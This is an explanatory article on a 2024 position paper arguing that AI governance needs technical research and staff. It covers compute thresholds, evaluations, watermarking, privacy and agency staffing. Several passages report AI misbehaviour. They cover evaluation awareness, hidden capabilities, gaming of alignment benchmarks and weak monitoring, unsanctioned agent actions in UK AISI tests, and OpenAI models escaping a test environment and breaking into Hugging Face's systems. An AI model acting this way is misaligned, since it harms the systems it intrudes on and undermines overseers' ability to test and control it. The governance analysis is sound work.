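# "Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance": the 2024 position paper and its case

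## What does the paper argue, and how?

AI governance is the set of processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes the work of legislatures, which pass laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and of standards bodies, courts, company boards and treaty negotiators. Most of this work is legal or political, but some of it depends on solving engineering problems. A duty to label AI-generated images is of little use unless the labels survive editing and someone can detect them. A rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation works only if someone can measure that computation. Technical AI governance is the technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. It overlaps with AI safety research, which tries to make systems behave well, but its aim is to give regulators, auditors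 and courts a way to find out whether they do and to act on the answer.

In June 2024, four researchers argued to the machine learning community that effective AI governance needs technical research and talent. They were Anka Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim of Stanford University, Lisa Soder of the London School of Economics, and Ben Bucknall of two Oxford institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their nine-page position paper defends a view and reports no experiments. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it as an oral presentation at its 2024 meeting in Vienna, a slot that only a small share of accepted papers gets.

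In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue that governments cannot put their current regulatory proposals into effect without targeted machine learning research, which they call urgent. They also argue that governance will be informed and effective only if technical researchers and policymakers work together more closely. They warn that poorly designed rules could burden researchers without making products safe, and could shut out small companies to the benefit of large ones.

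The paper closes with two calls to machine learning researchers that match its positions. It asks them to prioritize research that narrows the gap between the tools policies assume and the tools that exist, and to move closer to policymakers. Soder repeats both calls to researchers in *Position Paper at ICML*, a summary for interface, a European think tank where she also worked. Addressing the second call to researchers is slightly odd, because if public bodies lack technical staff, governments control most of the remedies, such as pay. Reuel and colleagues mention those remedies briefly and leave them for others to work out.

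### The argument in steps

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart fairly cleanly into six:

1. AI policies in the EU, the US and China rely on technical tools, for example to test models or trace AI-generated content.
2. Many of those tools are immature or do not exist.
3. Technical research can supply them.
4. Governing institutions need technical expertise to set priorities, to turn policy into concrete requirements and to enforce compliance.
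5. They do not have enough of it.
6. Machine learning researchers can help to fill the gap.

The first half of the paper supports its position on research, and the second half supports its position on collaboration. The halves are largely independent, because a government could have every tool it wanted but nobody able to use them, or have a well-staffed agency that lacks reliable measurement tools.

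The claim that research can supply the missing tools gets the least argument of the six. Reuel and colleagues list topics, such as better metrics for evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do or might cause) and secure ways for auditors to examine a model. They note that work on most of the topics has begun and that none is far enough along, but they do not estimate how likely any of it is to succeed. One of their own examples also involves a disagreement that a better algorithm will not settle. The AI Act expects developers to look for bias in their data, but Reuel and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness to measure bias against.

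Reuel and colleagues argue mostly by comparison with other fields that governments need technical expertise. To set priorities, governments need trustworthy information about what AI systems can do, just as climate policy draws on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and central banks draw on economic data. To show that turning policy into requirements also takes expertise, they cite the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of a piece of flight-control software, which was classified as low-risk and so avoided closer scrutiny. They acknowledge that scarce resources and industry pressure contributed too, so the case supports their premise but doesn't isolate the effect of missing expertise. For enforcement, they cite a proposed EU directive on AI liability that would have required someone to judge whether a developer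 had ignored established good practice. The European Commission dropped the proposal in 2025, but any rule that refers to the state of the art requires the same judgement.

Researchers can contribute to AI governance while keeping an academic job, by working on the open problems, serving on advisory panels, or joining the committees that write technical standards. They can also make a career of it in government, at think tanks, or in new organisations that audit AI systems. The authors acknowledge that such moves can reduce a researcher's income or set back their progress towards tenure.

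### How the authors read the laws

The evidence for the first two premises comes from five documents, the longest of which is the AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on uses such as hiring. It also sets rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it and report serious incidents.

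The two American documents are the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), a non-binding statement of principles, and Executive Order 14110 (2023), which required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The two Chinese regulations cover recommendation algorithms (2021) and "deep synthesis" (2022), which includes deepfakes and other AI-generated media.

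Reuel, Soder and colleagues sort the technical requirements in these texts under four headings: data, compute, models, and user interaction and output. Under each heading they quote passages, ask what a regulator or developer would need to comply, and compare that with the published research. The slides for the ICML talk on *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* show most plainly how they get from law to research questions. The slides pair the AI Act's duty to evaluate models with the question of how anyone could measure an evaluation's thoroughness. For the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they list several questions, including whether compute is a good proxy for risk and which computations should count.

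The authors call their reading of the documents a systematic review, but the paper gives no procedure for finding and selecting documents, which reviewers normally fix in advance. They say they chose the three jurisdictions for their weight in AI research and their influence on other countries' laws. But they leave out China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, citing lack of space in a footnote, even though the introduction presents the country's new generative AI rules as a leading example of how governments are responding. Those measures are more directly relevant to chatbots than either Chinese text the authors did analyse.

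Hand-picked passages are enough to establish that some rules assume tools nobody has, since that takes only one good example, but they cannot show what proportion of rules do. The "many" in the second premise therefore rests on the authors' judgement. The passages also differ in legal weight. The one on bias comes from a recital, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, and the Blueprint is not legally binding. The authors are more careful about their research topics, which they describe as illustrative examples, not a ranking by importance.

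### From a forum post to a research agenda

The idea appeared earlier in Mauricio Baker's *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a forum post for readers worried about large-scale risks from AI. Baker thought these readers often saw only two options, technical alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and non-technical governance work. Baker described a third kind of work, which is technical or draws heavily on technical expertise and helps mainly by making governance measures more likely to succeed. One expert estimated that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time workers were then doing such work with a focus on large-scale risks.

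Baker started from enforcement. An agreement to limit dangerous AI development holds only if someone can catch violators, and governments will accept inspection only if it is affordable and does not expose their secrets. Someone therefore has to engineer the inspection tools, much as nuclear inspectors rely on specialised equipment. The post's speculative examples included devices that count the computations on a chip and methods for detecting hidden data centres by their heat. It also covered information security, forecasting and technical standards, and a later update added model evaluations, which the original had underplayed. Most of the rules Baker was designing for did not exist yet, whereas by 2024 Reuel and colleagues could point to the article or section of a legal text that needed a tool.

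The position paper ends with a promise of a research agenda for the first of its two calls. That agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), came out in July 2024, with a journal version in 2025. Its 33 authors include Baker and three of the position paper's four. They distinguish three ways technical work can help. It can identify where intervention is needed, for instance by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can inform a choice between policies whose success depends on technical details. It can also enhance the available options, for example with methods that let an outside auditor test a model without seeing its internals.

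The larger addition is a grid. Its columns are four targets, close to the position paper's four headings, and its rows are six capacities, or things people need to be able to do to govern AI. Bucknall (2024) explained in a talk also called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that four of the capacities apply to each target separately and two apply across all of them. The table gives a sample of the problems.

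| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic training data | Tell AI training from other workloads | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Open datasets to outsiders without breaching privacy | Provide computing power for public research | Let third parties examine models | Give researchers access to usage records |
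| Verification | Check what data a model learned from | Check where chips are and what they run | Check claims about a model | Check audits and the origin of content |
| Security | Prevent extraction of training data | Build tamper-resistant hardware | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on systems in use |
| Operationalization | Translate governance goals into technical requirements (all targets) | | | |
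| Ecosystem monitoring | Track and forecast AI development, its risks and its environmental costs (all targets) | | | |

One example is the cell that combines verification and data. A developer (the "prover") has to convince an auditor (the "verifier") that a particular set of model weights W*, the numbers that training produces, resulted from training on a particular dataset D*. The developer might show the auditor a dataset free of private or stolen material and declare that the model was trained on it. Inspecting that dataset thoroughly wouldn't confirm the claim, because the developer may have used a different one.

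Choi and colleagues (2023) devised one protocol for this, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues describe its limits. It can miss small amounts of harmful data, which may be enough for an attacker to plant a backdoor. It does not work where the full training data is unknown beforehand, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The prover also has to hand over the data, weights and code, which few companies would do willingly. An alternative is membership inference, in which the auditor queries the model and infers from its responses whether a given item was in the training data. The agenda leaves open how to make such methods robust and how a developer could prove that a model never learned from a certain dataset.

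The position paper covered this ground in a few sentences, observing that outsiders have few ways to find out what went into a model. The agenda splits that complaint into separate problems. Assessment means finding out what is in an unknown dataset, access means getting permission to look at it, and verification means confirming a specific claim about it. Each calls for different methods and often different specialists, and the agenda includes a table that points cryptographers, hardware engineers and others to the problems that suit them. The agenda is also more cautious than the position paper. It takes no stand on whether any particular measure is desirable, does not claim that every problem has a solution, and warns that some aims conflict, since wide access to a model can weaken its security. It has no counterpart to the half of the position paper about staffing.

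### The response from researchers

Three of the paper's four authors, Bucknall, Soder and Reuel, later helped organise a venue for the field, ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), held in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. The other five organisers were Carlos Mougan, Siddharth Swaroop, Fazl Barez, Michael Osborne and Robert Trager. The schedule lists five contributed talks and 22 further papers. Soder, in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, announced that officials would attend from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (then called CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Canada's AI Safety Institute, which made the workshop a small attempt to answer the paper's second call as well as its first. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records a modest grant of $12,545. The organisers' page for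 the evening social, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), counts 225 attendees, though the invitation extended beyond workshop participants.

A second workshop took place in Seoul on 10 July 2026, though workshop slots had become harder to get. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and ran 44. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei justified theirs by arguing that the field still lacked a consistent, dedicated venue despite growing interest.

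The best paper of 2026 is an example of such research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it along with five others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours international limits on advanced AI. To check whether a data centre is running the model it declared, an auditor can feed the same inputs to that model on separate machines and compare the outputs. But chip arithmetic does not always give identical results, so the auditor would have to accept an approximate match, and an operator could hide information in the remaining variation. Naci Cankaya showed that most of the variation comes from how a developer arranges hardware and software. An auditor who knows that arrangement can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

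Other researchers have also adopted the agenda's vocabulary. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) call the grid the "Reuel-Bucknall taxonomy" and use it to sort research on AI in diplomacy and statecraft. Among 79,954 records they found 12 relevant papers, overwhelmingly about assessment, with little on access, verification or security. Their review covers only one narrow domain, and they think assessment is also the easiest place for a technical researcher to start.

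In March 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and its partners brought more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists to Washington to discuss how to turn technical research into policy. Their report, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), includes the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have", which is close to the position paper's second premise.

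## Do AI laws depend on tools that do not exist?

Some AI laws do depend on tools that do not exist, but this criticism covers three different situations. The tool may not have been built, it may exist but be too unreliable to act on, or a company may be able to follow a rule while nobody outside the company can confirm that it has. More research is the natural remedy for a missing tool, but a rule that outsiders cannot check may need a legal right of access more than a new tool.

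Reuel and colleagues do not sort their examples this way, although they concede that developers could comply with the US reporting rule for large models and that enforcing it would be the hard part. Under each of their four headings, they discuss a requirement that can be tested against events since 2024.

### Counting computation

The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

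A developer can do the sum on the back of an envelope. For an ordinary large language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

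Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a fifth above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. The developer would have had to notify the European Commission but not the US government. Cases near the threshold are more complicated because the AI Act's preamble also counts the operations spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, but the developer has the logs and can work out a reasonable figure.

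An outsider usually has neither number, since the leading developers rarely publish them, but can instead estimate training compute from the hardware. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand such chips would reach 1.2 × 10^25 operations in about 35 days. However, they might have spent that time processing customers' queries or training several smaller models.

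No one could tell those cases apart in 2024, when Reuel and colleagues wrote that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. They pointed to proposals for chips that would limit or report the number of computations they perform. In the 2025 version of their research agenda, they still treated checking chip workloads as an open problem. Naci Cankaya's 2026 result helps confirm which model a data centre is running, but not how much computation went into training it.

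Researchers who need to know which developers are above a threshold therefore rely on estimates. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a study of places that host no frontier developer, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used published third-party estimates of training compute to class France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere as below the threshold. Such estimates are good enough for a survey but would be weak evidence for fining a developer.

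The European threshold relies on developers to do their own calculations. The Commission can demand the supporting records, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A developer that keeps honest records can comply easily, but falsified records would be hard to detect by technical means.

The American reporting duty ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, uses the same threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

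### Testing what models can do

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues objected that many kinds of risk had no evaluation, and that it was often unclear whether existing evaluations measured what they were supposed to.

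A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but it is harder to show that a model is unable to. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better software around it, and no one knows how much testing is enough to rule that out. Benchmark questions that appear online can also end up in the next model's training data, and the score then partly measures memorization. Keeping the questions secret helps, but it makes the test harder for others to inspect. An evaluator who reaches a model through an ordinary interface sees its answers but learns little about its training or the company's safeguards.

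Article 55 also uses the word "standardised", but the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following it is a practical way to comply, but only a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, gives a developer the legal presumption that it has complied.

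Three assessments by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, illustrate what evaluations could establish by late 2026. All three concerned Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they differed mainly in the access METR had. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the resulting summary.

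The October review dealt with a harder question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support the view that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide, and that existing safeguards would probably contain the damage from some kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that "evaluation awareness" may be more common than it believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

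Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

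The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Since the veto gave them a reason to be gentle, their criticisms probably deserve more weight than their agreement.

The argument that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. A regulator then needs evidence that a model able to do serious harm would not do it, and the methods for producing that kind of evidence are the weakest. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught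 the models to game them. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature when companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

Better access does help. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the depth of its access let it make a statement about the limits of risk without the caveats its earlier work needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Someone who read only the company's conclusion would not have known that this was in dispute. METR needed Anthropic to share its data to find this out, but did not need a new algorithm.

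Evaluations can also go wrong when AI agents take unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. So Article 55 relies on tools that exist and are useful but remain unreliable on the questions that matter most. The legal consequences are largely European so far. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, which include the EU but neither the United States nor China, only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

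### Finding out what a model learned from

The laws discussed in the position paper require developers to handle personal data safely and to give people some control over how others use it. Reuel and colleagues identified two obstacles to this in 2024. It was difficult to find out what went into a model, and nobody had a robust way to stop a language model from revealing personal information it had memorised, such as a phone number, when prompted cleverly enough.

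Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code* that Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the Commission. They admit that in an earlier version of their work they mistakenly said the Act required an item-by-item record of trillions of tokens.

Their software turns parts of the Act into 43 automatic checks. In two corporate deployments, the checks found everything that a manual audit had found, with about 75 percent less labour, which is a promising result from a very small sample. One check verifies that the developer's summary exists and that a computer can read it, but not that it is true. Developers can easily meet the duty to publish a summary, but its truth is very hard to check because an auditor would need something like the protocol by Choi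 and colleagues, and few developers would willingly make the disclosures it requires.

Paul and Nandy also describe a gap further down the supply chain, where many companies build a chatbot on someone else's model and let it look up documents before it answers. In their example, one such company updates the documents, and the share of made-up answers rises from 4 to 9 percent. Because the model has not changed, the update does not trigger a new legal assessment. They found that existing tools did not keep a record of document changes that would expose such a problem.

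Preventing leaks is a separate task, and the difficulty there is more than a matter of access. The best mathematical guarantee comes from differential privacy, a way of training on data with carefully chosen random noise. A training method M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent, so the finished model reveals very little about that record. The guarantee weakens quickly when information repeats. If the same phone number appears in 100 records, the limit rises to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which offers no useful protection. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate. Developers can remove personal data before training or teach the model to refuse such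 requests, but neither method offers a comparable guarantee. In 2025 Reuel and colleagues still listed detecting and preventing data extraction as an open problem.

### Marking and detecting AI-generated content

A watermark is a signal hidden in AI-generated content that a detector can find. In one common design for text, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to split its vocabulary in half before choosing each word, then favours one half too slightly for readers to notice. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary writing should contain about 50 percent, and fewer than one in ten million 200-word passages would reach 140 by chance, so a passage that does is overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

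In a 20-word message, the same proportion, 14 favoured words, would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so short texts are hard to identify with confidence. Paraphrasing also makes identification harder, because every replaced word pushes the proportion of favoured words back towards half.

Detecting content that carries no watermark is much harder. The detector has no key to test against and must rely on subtle differences between human and machine output, which tend to shrink as models improve. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues noted significant advances in watermarking but found that unmarked text, images, audio and video were all difficult to detect. In the agenda a year later, they thought it unclear whether existing watermarking methods could deliver what policymakers wanted, or would keep working as AI became more capable.

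Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has nonetheless required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way that machines can read and detect. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

Article 50 requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider can comply with an imperfect watermark, so the duty does not depend on a tool that does not exist, although achieving its purpose may. Someone who wants to pass off a fake video as real can choose a model that adds no watermark, and anyone trying to expose the fake then needs the detector that the paper found missing. Marking will identify much of the content from companies that follow the rules, but the absence of a mark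 is only weak evidence that content is real.

### How far missing standards delayed the EU's rules

The strongest apparent confirmation of the paper's first claim came in July 2026, when the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
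| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules need standards because the Act's wording is general. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, and Paul and Nandy observe that it gives no number. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in the details. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August. The first harmonised standard did not appear until October 2026, and according to the European Parliament's timeline the rest were still in development.

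The amending regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to member states being late in setting up the national authorities that would apply the rules. The European Union does not say which mattered more. The European Commission named the same two causes when it proposed the change in November 2025, but it proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, which suggests it saw standards as the main bottleneck. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the new deadlines do not depend on the standards being ready.

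Missing standards were thus an official cause of the delay, and probably a major one, though not the only one. It is less clear whether missing research made the standards late. A standards committee can fall behind because nobody knows how to measure a chatbot's robustness, because its members disagree, or because its procedures are slow. The official texts do not separate these explanations. The one standard that has appeared covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and it probably required less new research than a standard for testing robustness or bias would.

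The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule even though the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Developers and the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces those rules, have to judge for themselves what counts as an adequate evaluation.

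## Do the bodies that govern AI lack technical staff?

An office that must decide for itself what counts as an adequate evaluation needs staff with the expertise to do so. The second half of the position paper argues that governments have too few such people. In late 2026, staffing varied a good deal between governments. The UK had built a large technical team, though it had no AI law to enforce. The EU, which did have such a law, had a much smaller team. The American testing centre was short of money and had no permanent head.

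### What governments need experts for

Reuel and colleagues identify work for technical experts at every stage of a policy, from its beginnings to its enforcement. Before a government can set sensible priorities, someone has to track what AI systems can do, test them, and explain the results to non-engineers. Their example of a body that does this is the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up to gather evidence on the risks of advanced AI.

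Once a government has picked a priority, officials have to turn it into requirements that someone can check. Lawmakers may agree that the riskiest systems deserve the most scrutiny, but officials still have to decide which systems those are and what their developers must report. Enforcement also requires experts to audit systems, examine developers' claims and help courts understand technical evidence. Reuel and colleagues add that a knowledgeable regulator deters violations, because companies take more care when they expect to be caught.

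The position paper cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when officials put a product in the wrong risk class. The plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off repeatedly, and the crashes killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) misjudged the risks of Boeing's MCAS software even though it employed many engineers and had certified aircraft for decades. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making this clear to all the officials responsible, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. The FAA's engineers lacked, among other things, information about MCAS that they could get only from Boeing. An AI regulator depends on developers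 in much the same way, so hiring experts will probably help most where the law also lets them demand documents and access.

### The figures on PhD graduates

Reuel and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are. They cite writers who had raised concerns about preparedness in the US, the UK and Germany. Their only figures show that less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while more than 65 percent went into the private sector and more than 25 percent stayed in academia.

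These numbers come from the 2016 edition of the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American computing departments, so they were already old in 2024. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which the paper cites for other statistics, had newer ones. It reported that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022 and 20 percent into academia, so the pull of industry had, if anything, grown stronger.

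Even a current figure for government's share of new AI PhDs would be weak evidence of a shortage. Most tax lawyers do not work for the tax authority, but that alone does not show that the authority is short of lawyers. AI agencies are also small compared with the supply of graduates. Suppose 400 people finish an AI PhD each year. Raising government's share from 1 percent to 5 percent would bring in 16 more people a year, which would transform an agency of 40 within a few years but change the statistic by only four percentage points.

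The survey also records only a graduate's first job. Some of the most valuable recruits arrive in mid-career, as Geoffrey Irving did when he left Google DeepMind for the British institute. Many useful recruits have no AI doctorate, because some of the work, such as checking how well a company protects its models, calls for a security engineer. A graduate who goes into government may also end up in a military laboratory and have no role in regulating AI. The low share is therefore consistent with a shortage of technical staff in AI governance, but also with agencies having all the staff they need.

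It is more informative to compare an agency's staff with its duties, which is possible, at least roughly, for three institutions.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 in July 2026, about half of them in the two main supervisory teams | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | Very small, with an acting director |
| Budget | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
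| Powers over developers | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines | None; relies on cooperation | None of its own; relies on cooperation |
| Output | First information requests in August 2026 | Published evaluations and testing software | Has stopped publishing its reports |

### The EU's AI Office

Of the three, only the AI Office can punish a developer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

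The 36-person team in the headline of Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) is the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official told Soares, for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. So about 72 people work in the two teams that matter most for enforcement. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

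The Office was slow to reach that size. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to open that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later it had just over 125 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of 2025, as Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By July 2026 it had grown by only about 20 people. Its workload meanwhile increased, because the law that postponed the high-risk rules also gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the Office's headcount does not include their staff.

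A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

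The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Soares explains that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, though ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as already under way. If all the posts went to the two teams, the teams would have about 110 people, 50 short of the campaigners' target.

The number of staff the Office needs depends on how many models it examines and how closely. If ten developers had models that posed systemic risk, the safety team could assign fewer than four people to each. Those few people would have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which are different specialisms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, but other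 developers would then get little attention.

The Office at least started quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, and put extra questions to developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler thought the Office had prepared well. He is a lawyer who represents developers of these models, so his opinion of the regulator carries some weight. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Assessing the answers is harder than sending good questions, however, and it is too early to tell how well the Office can do it.

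One of those incidents exposed a gap in the AI Act that lawmakers would have to fix, however many technical staff the AI Office had. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was unclear what the Office could do about it, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting that identified this gap. The reporting also found that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement, which better engineers could help with.

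### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can hire technical staff. In August 2025 it had roughly 90 technical employees, more than twice as many people as the EU's whole AI safety team had a year later. Within three months of its founding, it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. The EU AI Office, by contrast, went more than 100 days without a head of AI safety or a lead scientific adviser.

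The institute's staff released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, in 2024. That year the institute also published tests of new models jointly with its American counterpart. It also recorded the nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents mentioned earlier. Reuel and colleagues wanted governments to have this kind of evidence when setting priorities.

But the institute has no AI law to enforce and can't compel a company to hand over a model, so its success doesn't show that governments can staff a regulator equally well. Investigating a company that may be breaking the law takes lawyers and case handlers as well as researchers, and that work probably appeals less to people who want to do research.

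The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its purpose has also changed, at least in part. Like the British institute, it has relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

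Its leadership has been unstable too. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

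Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that displease the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The end of publication is a more definite loss, because unpublished findings can still inform officials but not outside researchers, Congress or the public.

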